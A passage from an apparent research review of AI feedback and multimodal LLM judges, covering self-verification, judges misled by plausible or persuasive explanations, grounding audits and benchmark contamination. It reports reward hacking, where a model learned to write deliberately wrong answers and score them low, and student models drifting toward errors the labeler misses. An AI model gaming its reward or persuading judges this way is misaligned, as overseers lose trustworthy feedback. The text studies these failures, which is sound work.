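A small calculation shows how unreliable verdicts can combine into useful feedback, and when they don't. Suppose answers A and B each contain ten claims, with one false claim in A and three in B. The labeler rejects each false claim with probability 0.7 and each true claim with probability 0.1, independently of its other verdicts. The answer with fewer rejections wins, and ties are discarded.

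On average the labeler rejects 0.7 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.6 claims in A and 3 × 0.7 + 7 × 0.1 = 2.8 in B. Let $D$ be the number of rejections in B minus the number in A. Its mean is 1.2. Each verdict contributes $p(1-p)$ to the variance, so the four false claims and sixteen true ones give

$$
\mathrm{Var}(D) = 4(0.7)(0.3) + 16(0.1)(0.9) = 2.28
$$

and a standard deviation of 1.51. $D$ is a whole number, so a normal approximation puts the boundaries of a tie at −0.5 and 0.5:

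$$
P(D>0) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.2-0.5}{1.51}\right) \approx 0.68, \qquad P(D<0) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.5-1.2}{1.51}\right) \approx 0.13
$$

Here $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. The labeler ranks 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.13), or about 84%, of the remaining pairs correctly. An exact sum over every combination gives 85%. A labeler that misses nearly a third of false claims can still rank most of the remaining pairs correctly, and the student improves over thousands of pairs.

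Changing the rejection rates changes the result a great deal. These figures are exact.

| What the labeler can detect | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Ties | Kept pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most errors | 70% | 10% | 19% | 85% |
| Errors at about the rate Chen and colleagues measured | 39% | 10% | 24% | 69% |
| No errors | 10% | 10% | 31% | 50% |
| A's error but none of B's | 70% in A, 10% in B | 10% | 26% | 27% |

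If the labeler can't see the relevant detail, it has no basis for rejecting false claims more often than true ones. Both answers then have ten claims, each with a 10% chance of rejection, so their ranking is random. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the mistakes cancel out and leave no consistent preference for the student to learn.

In the last row, the labels are less accurate than a coin toss. Suppose A invents a large, obvious object while B gets three faint details wrong. The labeler usually catches A's mistake and misses all of B's, so it ranks the less accurate answer higher in nearly three quarters of the kept pairs. Training on these pairs would teach the student to replace errors the labeler can detect with ones it can't.

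### When models check their own answers badly

The calculation assumes that the labeler's mistakes are independent, but with self-supervision they probably aren't. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open models answer questions about medical images and then judge, in a fresh conversation, whether their answers were right. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had produced the answer itself than if another model had, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were.

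The model often misread the image in the same way twice, even without a proposed answer to bias it. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it gave the same answer, or a compatible one, 79.0% of the time. On average, these checkers rejected wrong answers only about 11 percentage points more often than right ones. With a gap of that size in the calculation above (29% of false claims rejected and 18% of true ones), only 56% of the kept pairs are in the right order.

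Asking a narrower question also helped here. Jin and colleagues had the model produce a rival answer and reduce the disagreement to one small visual difference. A fresh copy of the model, which saw neither answer, examined the image for that difference. The model then decided which answer the observation supported. Acceptance of wrong answers fell to 39.5%. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on right and wrong answers, rose from about 55.5% to 61.2%, where guessing would score 50%.

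*Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests the verification gap on reasoning, using five vision-language models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. Each model answered geometry and other visual mathematics problems four or eight times. The final answer was either the most common one or the one the model picked as best after reading them all. Majority voting did better in 19 of 20 comparisons. One 7B model scored 48.3% on geometry with a single answer, 52.1% by majority vote over four, and 44.3% when it picked the answer itself. In half of the 20 comparisons, the models picked better when they couldn't see the image.

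This experiment is strong evidence against assuming that every vision-language model is better at checking answers than at producing them. It is weaker evidence against claim-by-claim feedback, because the models had to compare whole solutions to reasoning problems. Some solved the problem again instead of judging the answers they were given.

Models can learn to check themselves better, but the successful methods bring in outside information. In *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*, Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer a question and then score their own answer, using the true answers to reward accurate scores. With a simple reward, the model soon gave nearly every answer the top score, because most of its answers were already right. When the rewards for answering and scoring were added together,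 it learned to write obviously wrong answers and score them low. Rewarding the two separately, and rewarding scores that ranked right answers above wrong ones, fixed both problems, but the method still requires someone who knows the true answers.

### Which kind of verification gap applies to images

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives three reasons why checking an answer may be easier than producing one. A factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it, as when a model can confirm that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it can name the capital. A computational gap exists when a solution is hard to find but quick to test. An aesthetic gap exists when people can recognise great prose that they could never write.

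Claims about what is in a photograph fit the factual kind best. To answer "Is there a clock?", the model only has to recognize the clock and give a one-word answer, while "Describe this room" requires it to mention the clock unprompted. The computational kind mostly doesn't apply. Anyone can test a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but as Jin and colleagues point out, checking a visual answer may mean finding the same detail in the image again. Wu and colleagues' geometry problems require both finding visual details and reasoning through several steps, and the models had no quick way to check either.

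Davidson and colleagues studied only facts in text, so applying their results to images is an inference, though a useful one. They taught models invented facts and found that with too little exposure, the models could neither verify nor produce a fact. With more exposure they could verify it, and with enough they could usually produce it too. Commercial models showed the same pattern. For basketball games around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. It never became reliable on winning lottery numbers, which receive little lasting coverage.

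If perception works similarly, the gap should be widest for things a model can only partly make out. The model will rarely make mistakes about an obvious sofa, and it can't correct mistakes about a detail too faint for it to see. That would help explain why Qwen2.5-VL gained so much less than LLaVA 1.5, although nobody has tested it directly.

The feedback removes errors that the labeler can detect, but it doesn't enable the labeler to see anything it couldn't see before. OSCAR's 7B student invented far fewer objects after training, but its POPE score rose only from 85.9 to 86.2, and its descriptions covered slightly fewer of the objects in AMBER's images. Han and colleagues show a photograph of a parking meter that charges $4 an hour. LLaVA 1.5 gave the price as $4.20 before training on its own feedback and as $7.23 afterwards.

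## How well do AI judges check claims against an image?

An AI judge may not check a claim against an image even when it could. If an answer mentions a kettle on the stove, the judge can look for the kettle in the photograph, or it can accept the claim because kitchens usually have one. Both methods usually give the right verdict, so it is hard to tell from a judge's accuracy on ordinary examples which one it uses.

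Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, separated cases where a judge misreads the image from cases where it reads the image correctly but still misjudges the answer. They took correct answers, changed a visual detail such as a colour or a count, and left the reasoning intact. Then they had judges score both versions, and also asked the judges directly about the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to score the correct version higher in 30.5% of cases. In 14.0% of cases it also got the direct question wrong, so it had misread the image. In the other 16.4%, more than half of its failures, it answered the direct question correctly, so it could evidently see the detail.

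### A plausible explanation changes the verdict

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how easily text can override the image. In its benchmark, JUPE (October 2026), a judge gets an image, a question and a proposed answer, and rates the answer from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The researchers then keep all three the same and add a short explanation arguing that the answer is right. They tested 14 judges on 180 questions, 96 with wrong answers and 84 with right ones.

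GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers and three kinds of explanation: a plain justification written after the fact, the step-by-step reasoning that had led to the answer, and an explanation using one of 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery and threats.

| Average over 14 judges (%) | No explanation | Plain justification | Step-by-step reasoning | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4 | 29.7 | 28.6 | 29.9 |
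| Right answers rejected | 23.3 | 12.6 | 11.7 | 12.6 |

The judges were bad at catching wrong answers, and adding any plausible explanation made them worse. Deliberate persuasion misled them no more than a plain justification did. Judges accepted even 36 to 39% of the wrong answers they had called definitely incorrect once those answers came with a plausible explanation.

When judges saw explanations, their overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because they also stopped rejecting some of the right answers. Judged by accuracy alone, explanations would seem to do almost no harm.

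Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to analyse yes/no decisions, separates two things that accuracy mixes together. Discrimination is how well a judge tells wrong answers from right ones. The criterion is how much doubt it needs before it rejects anything. A smoke alarm with its sensitivity turned down gives fewer false alarms and misses more fires, but it has become no better or worse at telling smoke from steam. If $R_w$ is the share of wrong answers a judge rejects and $R_r$ the share of right answers it rejects, then

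$$
d' = z(R_w) - z(R_r), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R_w) + z(R_r)\right]
$$

Here $z$ converts a rate to a position on the standard normal curve, with 50% at zero. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means the judge accepts claims more readily. Calculated from the averages in the table, $c$ falls from −0.46 to −0.84 with a plain justification, and $d'$ rises from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues calculated both values for each judge and got similar results. On average, $c$ fell by 0.39, well beyond what chance would explain, while $d'$ rose by only 0.04, which could be due to chance.

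The explanations mostly made judges more lenient. Their effect on discrimination is less certain, because the interval for the change runs from −0.16 to +0.26, which is wide relative to the starting value of about 0.5. That starting value is also very low. A judge with that much discrimination and a neutral criterion would be right only about 61% of the time.

The leniency depends on what the explanation contains. When Cai and colleagues added generic filler about "key visual elements", judges became very slightly stricter. When they attached reasoning from a different question, judges became much stricter and rejected 54% of the right answers. The judges evidently read the explanation and reward it for supporting the answer, whether or not it fits the picture. They also use the picture, since replacing it with a blank one made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of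 44 comparisons.

### Which questions the judges got wrong

Cai and colleagues kept only questions that at least one current model could answer, which affects how alarming these numbers are. They sampled about 300 questions from each of six existing datasets and had GPT-5.4 attempt them with extended thinking. They then dropped any it got wrong or flagged as ambiguous, mislabeled or based on a poor image.

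The judges, however, ran at the lowest reasoning setting each company offers. When they answered the questions themselves, they got 52.1% right on average. GPT-5.4 had solved all of the questions with extended thinking but got only 58.9% right without it. As a judge, it rejected only 35.4% of wrong answers, even when no explanation came with them. The results may therefore understate what a judge can do with more time. But when Cai and colleagues asked judges to reason before giving a verdict, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers.

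The wrong answers were also natural mistakes by a competent small model, and other models are probably prone to such mistakes. To test easy questions, Cai and colleagues added 70 that nearly all their screening models could solve, and had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers shown without an explanation and 77% of those shown with a persuasive one. That drop is smaller than on the main set, but here the judges' not knowing the right answer can't explain much of it.

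The main set covers three kinds of question, and the effect was not the same in each.

| Kind of question | Wrong answers rejected, no explanation | With plain justification | Right answers rejected, no explanation | With plain justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 43.8% | 35.6% | 25.0% | 13.0% |
| Medical images | 36.5% | 27.1% | 24.8% | 13.8% |
| Hallucination-prone questions | 50.9% | 30.0% | 20.1% | 10.8% |

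The judges did best on the hallucination questions, which most resemble the photographs in the AI feedback experiments, but their performance also fell the most there. The gap between the two rejection rates shrank from about 31 points to 19 on these questions, while it stayed about the same or grew slightly on charts and medical images. The judges seem to have become worse at telling true claims from false ones, as well as changing how readily they reject claims, though this result may not hold up because there were so few questions of each kind.

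A separate test on everyday photographs had a similar result. Twelve judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers about which object a question referred to when the answers came without an explanation. They rejected 57.5% when the answers came with a plain justification, and 50.3% when Cai and colleagues also drew a red box around the wrongly named object. The box showed where the object was but gave no evidence that the answer was right.

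On the main set, explanations did not make two of the 14 judges accept more wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and between 63.5% and 67.7% with one. Its criterion moved by the same small amount whether the explanation was plausible or empty filler, so the explanation's argument seems to have had little effect. GPT-5.6 Luna improved more, from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%, and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But it started from a very low rate, and explanations swayed it like the others on the everyday photographs. I think Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only convincing exception. It was also the best of the 14 at catching wrong answers that came with explanations, which suggests that the problem isn't inherent in AI judging.

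These results help explain why splitting answers into claims worked so well in RLAIF-V. Its labeler saw each claim without a supporting argument, which is close to JUPE's condition without explanations. A judge that grades whole answers sees each claim together with its supporting text. When Cai and colleagues combined the answer and explanation in one response, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 when the two were separate.

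Leniency would do little damage to preference pairs if it affected both answers equally, because only the ranking matters. It becomes a problem when one answer is better argued. In JUPE, judges rejected 29.7% of wrong answers that had a plain justification and 23.3% of right answers that had none. Training with a judge that treats those two groups almost alike encourages a student model to write justifications.

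### Does the verdict change when the picture does?

*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) changes the picture and keeps the text the same. Suppose some reasoning about a bar chart claims that the tallest bar is blue when it is red. The researchers edit the chart to make that bar blue, show the judge the same text, and see whether the verdict changes. A judge that relies on the picture should now accept the claim.

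Their first score, the verdict grounding score, is the share of verdicts that change after such an edit minus the share that change after re-encoding the image without changing what it shows. I'll call this the following score. The second, the grounded-error detection rate, uses only the original image. The judge scores the correct text and the text with the false claim, and the rate, which I'll call the detection score, is how often it scores the correct text higher.

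A low following score doesn't prove that the judge ignores the picture, because a verdict can only follow an edit that the judge can make out. If the judge read the original bars correctly but couldn't read the edited one, its verdict would stay the same, as it would if the judge had never looked. The detection score separates these cases because, when the two texts are equally plausible, a judge that ignores the picture can't choose the correct one more than half the time.

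Khanbayov and Kurban show how to work out the share of missed edits. Let $\pi_1$ be the probability that the judge reads the relevant detail correctly in the original picture, and $\pi_2$ the same probability in the edited one. Let $N$ be the rate at which its verdicts change after harmless re-encoding. If the verdict depends only on whether the judge's reading of that detail matches the text, the detection score $D$ equals $\pi_1$. If the judge also never misreads the original as showing exactly the false value, the following score $F$ equals $\pi_2 - N$. Therefore

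$$
\pi_1 - \pi_2 = D - F - N
$$

On 100 chart questions, the open model LLaVA-OneVision had a detection score of 0.65 and a following score of 0.21, and 3% of its verdicts changed after re-encoding. The formula gives 0.65 − 0.21 − 0.03 = 0.41, so its accuracy in reading the detail fell by 41 percentage points after the edit. An auditor who had only the following score might have rejected the judge for ignoring the image.

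The audit tested nine judges on four sets of questions. The following score was no higher than the detection score in 35 of the 36 combinations. In six, the following score was below 0.20 while the detection score was above one half, which Khanbayov and Kurban count as false alarms. On the two larger sets, the median judge registered only about 54% of the edits whose details it could otherwise read. The 54% figure is less reliable than it looks because one of those sets has yes/no answers, so misreading the original gives the false value and the formula doesn't strictly apply.

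The most extreme case is Llama-3.2-Vision on 22 questions about state capitals, each with a map that highlights one state. It preferred the correct text every time, for a detection score of 1.00, but its verdict never followed the edit to the map, for a following score of 0.00. The edit did affect the judge's raw scores, which fell from an average of 8.2 to 6.5 when the map changed, but individual scores rarely crossed the threshold that Khanbayov and Kurban used to turn them into verdicts. A low following score can thus mean that a judge ignored the picture, that it couldn't make out the edit, or that its verdict was too coarse to show a change in its raw score.

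Eight of the nine judges were already old by the time of the audit. The newest, Gemini-3.5-Flash, had the best average on both scores.

| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Questions | Detection score | Following score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 100 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Illusions and other hallucination-prone images | 104 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Comparisons of bar sizes | 16 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| State capitals on a map | 22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
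| Average of the four | | 0.87 | 0.70 |

GPT-4o averaged 0.65 on detection and 0.43 on following, so newer judges seem to use the image more. Still, Gemini-3.5-Flash failed to rate the correct text above text with a false reading of the chart in more than a quarter of the chart cases. The chart sample deserves the most weight because samples of 16 or 22 questions are too small to establish much.

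Neither score can replace testing a judge on its actual job. When the eight older judges had to pick the best of several candidate texts about a chart, they chose one with a visual error from about a tenth to more than half of the time, depending on the judge. Neither score reliably predicted which judges would do this most often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest detection score on charts, 0.21, but was the best at picking.

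### The gap between judges and people

Khanbayov and Kurban inserted their errors deliberately, and JUPE's wrong answers all come from one small model. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) used real answers from 23 models and agents and compared judges' choices with people's on 4,000 pairs. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the human preference 74 to 80% of the time, depending on the task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 66 to 75% of the time, and people more than 90%.

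Part of that gap comes from how Hu and colleagues built the test. For three of the four tasks, they discarded pairs on which nine AI judges had almost all agreed, because those were too easy. They also discarded pairs on which people disagreed strongly or had no clear preference. The first step lowers the judges' scores, and the second makes people look more consistent than they are. A random sample of answers would show a smaller gap.

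Those three tasks also involve choosing the better generated or edited image, rather than checking a claim about a given photograph. The fourth, visual reasoning, is closer to that. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, March 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.5% on it, GPT-5 70.2% and GPT-4o 51.9%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Judges on this task also favoured answers that came with pictures, such as a sketch of the problem. Like the red box in JUPE, a sketch can look like evidence without being any. The judges scored 28 to 49 points higher when people had preferred an answer with an image than when people had preferred one with only text.

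Judges have improved. The best reached 72% on the first *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, February 2025), though its pairs were different and probably easier. The highest later figure on the second benchmark is 77.0%, from Kumar and colleagues' own judge, against 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Open models not specially trained as judges remain well behind. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reports 64.6% for one with 32 billion parameters. The strongest models of December 2026 are much more capable than Gemini 3 Pro and may well do better.

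High scores on such benchmarks also deserve some suspicion. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in another test, VL-RewardBench, overlap with RLAIF-V's training data. Models trained on that data got 80% of the overlapping pairs right, compared with 60 to 64% for models not trained on it. Their lead disappeared on the remaining pairs.

### Making judges look first

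The obvious remedy is to have the judge record what it sees before the answer can influence it. Kumar and colleagues have the judge describe the images, list the claims in each answer, check each claim against its own description, and then give scores. The order matters because a model tends to draw less on the image as its judgement gets longer.

This raised the accuracy of an open Qwen3-VL model from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning when used as a prompt, without training. With 500 pairs in each test, the second gain could easily be chance. Training then raised the same model's accuracy over the whole benchmark from 58.5% to 77.0%, a large improvement for a judge that uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time. But that training included about 70,000 examples and a reward for reaching the same verdict when the two answers swap places, so we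 can't credit all of the gain to looking first. Kumar and colleagues also concede that a judge could learn "consistency theater", where its descriptions agree with its verdict but have little to do with the image.

Park and colleagues trained a judge on examples of this failure. For each correct answer, they made one version with a false visual detail and another with both a false detail and bad reasoning, then rewarded the judge for ranking the three in that order. The middle version's only flaw is the false detail, so a judge can't reliably rank it by how well it reads. On the test described earlier, a 7B judge's error rate fell from 23.5% to 14.3%. Errors from misreading the image fell from 9.4% to 6.7%, and errors in which the judge could identify the detail but didn't use it fell from 14.1% to 7.6%.

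That is good evidence that training can narrow the gap between what a judge sees and what it uses. Training improved judging in general much less, raising agreement with people on ordinary pairs, excluding ties, from 62.3% to 64.5%. In a separate comparison, agreement reached 64.1% after training on ordinary preference data and 64.8% after training on the altered answers with the ranking reward.

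Simpler fixes have drawbacks. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) had judges answer the question themselves and use their own answer as a reference. This helped them reject an answer that named a park when the name wasn't visible in the picture. But it also led them to reject a correct answer because it mentioned a sign's position, which their own answer had left out. In JUPE, telling judges to be conservative about accepting answers raised one model's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points but slightly lowered another's.

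### Relying on a judge for images nobody has inspected

Suppose someone has 100 answers about images they haven't looked at, each with a plain justification, and 80 are right. At the average rates in JUPE, a judge would accept about 84 of them, and 14 of those would be wrong. It would reject 16, and 10 of those would be right. An accepted answer would have only an 83% chance of being right, up from 80% before judging. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, that chance would be about 92%. JUPE's questions are harder than most, but even at the rates for everyday photographs, a judge would still accept 8 or 9 of the 20 wrong answers.

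Judges can mislead even more about how good a model is overall. In JUPE's main set, 47% of the answers were right, yet with plain justifications the average judge accepted 78% of them. Someone who took the acceptance rate for the model's accuracy would be off by more than 30 points. They could correct for this by checking a sample of images by hand and measuring how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers:

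$$
\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{share accepted} - \text{share of wrong answers accepted}}{\text{share of right answers accepted} - \text{share of wrong answers accepted}}
$$

With JUPE's figures, that is (0.783 − 0.703) / (0.874 − 0.703), or about 47%. Dividing by only 0.17 multiplies any sampling error in the acceptance rate by about six, so a useful estimate from a weak judge requires many answers. The sample also has to resemble the rest, including in how persuasive the answers are.

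A person in this position should remove the explanations where possible and have the judge rule on one claim at a time. They should also mix some false claims about unedited images in with the true ones and count how many of the false ones the judge catches. When they check images themselves, they should include answers the judge accepted, because any errors it missed will be among those.

Judges are far more reliable when somebody has already determined what the image shows and they only have to compare two pieces of text. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), a judge compared models' answers with a reference answer, and a human auditor accepted 718 of its 719 decisions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gives its judge a reference answer and withholds the image so that the judge can't reinterpret it.

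Someone who hasn't inspected their images has no reference answers. For ordinary photographs, they could write some in an afternoon by looking at the images, but looking wouldn't give them reference answers for a scan that seems normal to every specialist.

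## Are claims about images easier to supervise than inferences and expert judgements?

Describing a photograph may be about the easiest task to supervise, and if so, we can learn little about harder cases from the success of AI feedback there. The argument that it is so easy rests on several features of the task, each of which supports a different part of Yu and colleagues' method.

### What makes a photograph easy to supervise

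The labeler in RLAIF-V sees the same picture as the student. Without the picture, it could only guess the answer to "Does the clock read around 11:20?" A house buyer reading an inspector's report on the roof has this problem, because even if the report is clear, the buyer hasn't seen the roof.

RLAIF-V scores an answer by splitting it into claims and counting the rejected ones, which makes sense only if each claim can be true or false independently of the others. Claims in a description mostly can. If a model describes a woman at a counter and invents a kettle beside her, the claim about the woman is still true. In a mathematical proof, one false step can invalidate everything after it, even if each later step follows correctly from the one before, so a count of bad steps would rate a worthless proof as nearly perfect. A correct final answer doesn't guarantee that the steps are correct either.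 For Multimodal RewardBench, their test of AI judges, Yasunaga and colleagues collected model solutions to maths problems about pictures, all with correct final answers, and had experts check the reasoning. They discarded 40% of the samples because the reasoning was flawed.

The labeler's questions also need yes-or-no answers that people would agree on, which is why RLAIF-V removes opinions before any questions are asked. Whether an operation is worth the risk for a frail 85-year-old has no such answer, since it depends partly on what the patient wants. People can disagree about photographs too. Some of Yasunaga and colleagues' annotators disagreed about whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil, which the picture didn't show but anyone in the garage could have checked. The annotators were unanimous about whether an answer was correct only 61% of the time, and 75% after they were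 told to consider only major, objective errors.

Cheap auditing plays no part in the training, but Yu and colleagues relied on it to know that the training had worked. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), another test of judges, reports that a person needed about 65 seconds to check and label a pair of answers. At that rate, one person could check all 3,785 candidate pairs in about 68 hours. People are also still good at simple visual tasks. In *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2025), seven people averaged 96.5% on tasks such as counting shapes and reading letters against a noisy background, while the best of eight models, mostly from 2024, averaged about 50%. College-level questions are much more expensive to audit. Yasunaga and colleagues needed experts in 30 subjects, three for each answer, and offered them $250 an hour.

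Finally, the student's errors look like guesses. A model that adds a potted plant to its description of a living room isn't trying to deceive the labeler. RLAIF-V depends on this when it adds up thousands of unreliable verdicts, because the labeler's mistakes cancel out only if they don't line up with the student's. A dishonest taxpayer, by contrast, puts false entries where the auditor can't check them. This is the least secure of the advantages, because even without any intent to deceive, a student can drift toward errors the labeler misses.

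None of these advantages is inherent to images. A restaurant bill has all of them, but a scan that looks normal to every specialist can't be audited easily, and without that audit we can't tell whether the other advantages help.

### Two benchmarks that seem to disagree

If visual claims are easier to supervise, judges should be better at them than at reasoning. Multimodal RewardBench seems to confirm this, but Li and colleagues concluded from their own test that judges fail mainly at basic perception. In both tests, a judge picks the better of two answers, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows the four strongest judges among those evaluated on both.

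| Judge (% correct) | Multimodal RewardBench: visual questions | Multimodal RewardBench: maths | VL-RewardBench: hallucination | VL-RewardBench: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-90B | 77.1 | 56.3 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.2 | 68.9 | 72.5 | 64.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 62.3 |

Each judge's reasoning scores on the two benchmarks differ by at most 7 points, but its visual scores differ by 15 to 31 points. This leaves the question of why the benchmarks' visual questions differ so much in difficulty.

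Yasunaga and colleagues took short visual questions with known answers and created each wrong answer by substituting another option or number. A judge can pick the correct answer in such a pair by solving the question itself. In their maths pairs, the same model wrote both answers with full working, and the error in the wrong one was the model's own. The 20-point advantage for visual questions therefore combines the effect of the questions being visual with the effect of the answers being short and their mistakes artificial.

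The same benchmark contains a fairer comparison. One category pairs long answers about images, including captions, that real models wrote and of which annotators judged only one correct. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 63% on these pairs, below their scores on maths. Some of the errors were of fact or reasoning, and the labels are probably noisier than those for maths. Still, the visual advantage disappeared when the answers were long and the mistakes natural.

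To make their test hard, Li and colleagues had four small models judge a large pool of general and hallucination pairs, three times each, and kept only the pairs that all four got wrong. They didn't filter the reasoning pairs this way, so the test makes general and hallucination pairs look harder relative to reasoning pairs than they are. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four filtering models, scored 19.1% on the hallucination pairs, far below chance, and 51.1% on the reasoning pairs. When Li and colleagues instead drew pairs at random with the same mix of tasks, Gemini models scored above 95%.

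Their results therefore don't support the conclusion that perception is the main weakness of AI judges, but they do show that both small and large judges miss a persistent minority of visual errors. In 531 of the 895 pairs that people tagged by type of error, the error concerned whether an object was in the picture. Models check such claims well when asked about them directly, but the typical answer in this benchmark is about 100 words long, and the judge has to find the false claim before it can check it.

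After the filter, people checked the 3,785 pairs that had fooled all four small models and kept only 932. They discarded the others because the label was wrong, both answers were bad, the answers differed only in style, the image was poor, or the question needed an expert. So when weak judges unanimously disagree with a label about an image, there is a good chance that the label or the question is at fault.

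Training also affects which claims a judge assesses accurately. *BaseReward* (2025) describes a 7B judge trained only on RLAIF-V's preference pairs. It scored 92.4% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs and 55.4% on its reasoning pairs. Memorization presumably accounts for some of the hallucination score, because RLAIF-V and VL-RewardBench overlap. A judge of the same size trained on seven datasets, including text-only ones, scored 92.2% on hallucination and 81.8% on reasoning. The wide gap between the first judge's scores therefore seems to come largely from its training data.

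The two benchmarks suggest that a single short claim about a picture is easier to judge than a chain of reasoning, but that a long description containing a natural mistake is about as hard to judge as the reasoning. Similarly, judges in JUPE did best on hallucination-prone questions, but only when the answers came without explanations.

### Errors of seeing and errors of reasoning

These scores can't cleanly separate perception from reasoning, because a model that misreads a diagram will usually get the maths wrong too. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate the two using visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. In one condition, a model answered from the images alone. In the other, a model first described each image separately, so that the descriptions couldn't give away the rule, and a model then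 answered using both the descriptions and the images.

On one set of puzzles, LLaVA-1.5 solved 22.0% alone, 34.5% with its own descriptions, and 82.5% with GPT-4o's descriptions. GPT-4o alone solved 93.0%, so better perception closed most of the gap between the weak model and the strong one. Wang and colleagues also examined the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception. They probably undercounted reasoning failures a little, because they classified each failure by its earliest mistake, and perception comes before reasoning. A model that misread the picture might have reasoned incorrectly even if it had read the picture correctly.

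Both of those models are old, and the balance looks different in newer ones. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) had five models describe each of 209 puzzles made from everyday images and then try to solve it. Another model compared each description with a human-verified one, and agreed with human checkers about 93% of the time. The following counts come from the percentages the paper reports.

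| Model | Wrong answers out of 209 | Wrong despite a correct description | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 153 | 12 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 101 | 40 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 18 | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 21 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 16 | 84% |

The weakest model almost never described the picture correctly, which is the main reason almost none of its errors followed a correct description. The two 2026 models made few mistakes, but most came after they had described the picture correctly. Comparing the description with the picture, claim by claim, would not have caught these mistakes. If this pattern holds more widely, checking a model's descriptions of images will catch a smaller share of its errors as its perception improves.

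That conclusion is tentative, partly because the last two rows rest on 25 and 19 wrong answers. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also had to choose puzzles whose contents people could put into words, which left out mental rotation and three-dimensional shapes, and those may still be hard for models to see. OpenAI's o3 solved 40% of the rotation puzzles with everyday objects without tools and 92% when it could crop and rotate the images and run code, though the tools gave it extra computation as well as a better view.

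A description is also an imperfect record of what a model saw. Claude Opus 5 solved 27 of the 30 puzzles for which its description failed the check. In some of those cases the checking model may have been too strict. In others Claude may have used details it never wrote down, which a supervisor who read only the description would have missed.

A model can also misperceive an image and still answer correctly. In a separate part of their study, Kanade and Ganu checked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's written reasoning on 150 puzzles. It got about 62 right, and a supervisor who looked only at final answers would have rewarded all of them. But the reasoning for around 18 of those contained a visual mistake, and only 34 had no errors at all.

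That matters because developers often train reasoning models by rewarding right final answers. In *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how closely this reward tracks correct perception and correct reasoning. Their models had to copy a Sudoku grid or a network diagram from an image into text, and then solve it. The researchers had generated the images from text, so they could check each copy against the original. The reward correlated at 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning but only 0.34 to 0.43 with correct perception. A model that copies the grid perfectly but makes a mistake in the solution gets no reward, just like a model that misreads half the digits.

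The remedy is to reward perception separately, if somebody can check it. The next table shows how closely several rewards tracked whether the copy was right, with 1 being perfect.

| Reward | Network diagrams | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 0.35–0.41 | 0.42–0.43 |
| The student's own check, one attempt | 0.32–0.37 | 0.46–0.47 |
| The student's own check, four attempts | 0.66–0.67 | 0.70–0.71 |
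| A stronger model's check | 0.96 | 0.72–0.75 |

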